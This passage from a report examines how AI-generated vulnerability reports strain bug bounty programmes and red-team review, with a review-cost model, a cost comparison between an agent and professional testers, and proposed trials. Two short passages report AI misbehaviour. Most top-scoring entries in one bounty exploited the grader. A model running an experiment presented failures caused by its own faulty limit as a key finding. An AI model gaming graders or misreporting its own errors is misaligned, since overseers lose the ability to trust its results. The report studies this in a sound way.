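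The better reports were harder to deal with in one respect, because the maintainers couldn't ignore them. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that these reports are typically accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest. In October, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, and Stenberg spent most of a week on them, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 2026).

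Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that each report still takes as much work, but more people can help with it. Posting reports publicly also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before it is fixed, so curl keeps the more serious reports private.

Other programmes have changed their rewards or entry rules:

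- The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of its payouts had rewarded the discovery of flaws and only 20% had supported fixing them.
- The Node.js project lost its rewards as a result, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains. It has also introduced a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports.
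- GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
- Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. The pause is temporary, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

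So Google was still complaining about invalid reports months after Stenberg said that curl's were mostly accurate. This may be because Google still offered money, which gives people a reason to submit even poor reports. But this is only a guess, because the programmes cover different software and attract different people.

### When checking costs more than searching

Suppose N reports arrive each week, a share v of them are valid, each takes h hours to check, and the reviewers have H hours. The number of valid flaws they can confirm in a week is about

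v × min(N, H/h).

Once N exceeds H/h, extra reports only lengthen the queue. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides for an October talk, Stenberg estimates that the work takes "hours to days per issue". At three hours each, ten reports a day would take 210 hours a week to check, which is more than five full-time reviewers could do. A team with half that time could check 35 reports a week and, if 15% were valid, confirm about five vulnerabilities. If the number of reports doubled, the team would still confirm about five. It would confirm about ten if the share of valid reports doubled, or if each report took half as long to check.

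The cost of reviewing reports also changes how ARTEMIS compares with the professionals. The table assumes that both the professionals and reviewers earn $60 an hour and that each report takes three hours to review.

| Tester | Valid reports | Search cost per valid report | Cost per valid report including review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version of ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | $30 | $360 |
| Better version of ARTEMIS | 9 of 11 | $66 | $286 |
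| Ten professionals | 69 of 71 | $87 | $272 |

The cheapest searcher becomes the most expensive because reviewers spend so much time on its mistakes. The professionals in the study actually received about $200 an hour, which would raise their total to about $475. The comparison also counts a flaw once for each professional who reported it. The table therefore shows that an agent's hourly price is a poor guide to what its findings cost, but not that people are cheaper than agents.

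Duplicates also waste reviewers' time. *High-Quality Chaos* describes very detailed duplicate reports, which Stenberg attributes to AI. By contrast, although most of the professionals in the study by Lin and colleagues found the same two flaws, most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people each. A varied group of people may therefore still find flaws that more runs of the same agent would miss.

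Review is probably harder in AI red teaming than in software security. A curl maintainer can often run a short program to see whether a bug is real, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers can use automated graders, though in Anthropic's bounty most of the best-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the grader. An agent that can make thousands of attempts would presumably find a grader's weaknesses sooner than a person.

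### What people still decide

Automated testing still needs people to choose the target, write the instructions and decide whether the result matters. The experiment by Feffer and colleagues suggests that the instructions people write can change what automated attackers achieve. Judging whether a result matters often requires knowing how people use the system. For example, many of the flaws that AI now finds in curl are real, but they depend on combinations of settings that Stenberg thinks nobody is likely to use, so fixing them protects hardly anyone.

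Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how well models handle this kind of judgement in its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A red-teaming agent that made the same mistake would report a fault in its own test as a flaw in the target.

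Newer models have not solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks involved research and design, so the results are only indirect evidence about red teaming. Models can also do more than they used to. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

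### Which conditions matter more, and which less

Pay and hours matter less when the work consists of trying many variations and success is easy to confirm. A developer that wants 10,000 rewordings of a known attack has little reason to pay people to write them. Rewards for easily demonstrated flaws may also attract more machine-written reports than reviewers can handle. The Google study can't confirm this, because Wang and colleagues ended their main dataset in 2024, partly to avoid the effect of AI tools.

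Time and pay matter more for people who design new tests, direct agents towards neglected areas and interpret surprising results. First-hand knowledge also remains valuable, because an agent is unlikely to ask about the history of Oscarville unless someone tells it to. Outside testers will increasingly need computing credits and good tools as well, since an expert without agents can test far less than one with them.

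Reviewers' working conditions may now deserve the most attention. Stenberg describes curl's main maintainers as strained and overloaded, and tired reviewers are more likely to miss a serious flaw or reject a valid report. Paying for review and fixes, which received only a fifth of the Internet Bug Bounty's payouts, could improve security more than raising rewards for discovery again.

Entry rules such as Node.js's protect reviewers' time but could shut out good newcomers, as could the reputation system proposed after the OLMo bounty. A programme could instead let each newcomer submit one report and accept more only if that one is valid.

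### Measuring the shift

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring agents on confirmed vulnerabilities in complex systems, using a list of known flaws that is kept up to date, and running each agent repeatedly because its results vary. This is a better basis for comparing agents than the number of reports or the hourly cost of an agent, neither of which would show whether human conditions matter less.

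Organisers could extend this approach to people by planting flaws of different kinds in an AI model and giving the same total budget to three groups: people without agents, agents alone, and people directing agents. The budget would have to cover computing, wages and the reviewers' time. Reviewers would grade blind, as in a trial of pay. Organisers would randomly assign the people directing agents either 10 or 40 hours.

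If the extra 30 hours added few severe flaws, human time would matter less than advocates of longer contracts believe, at least for those kinds of flaw. The organisers should also record which flaws only people found, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. If the number of these flaws kept falling for software vulnerabilities but not for cultural or medical harms, developers would know where human testers' pay and time still matter.
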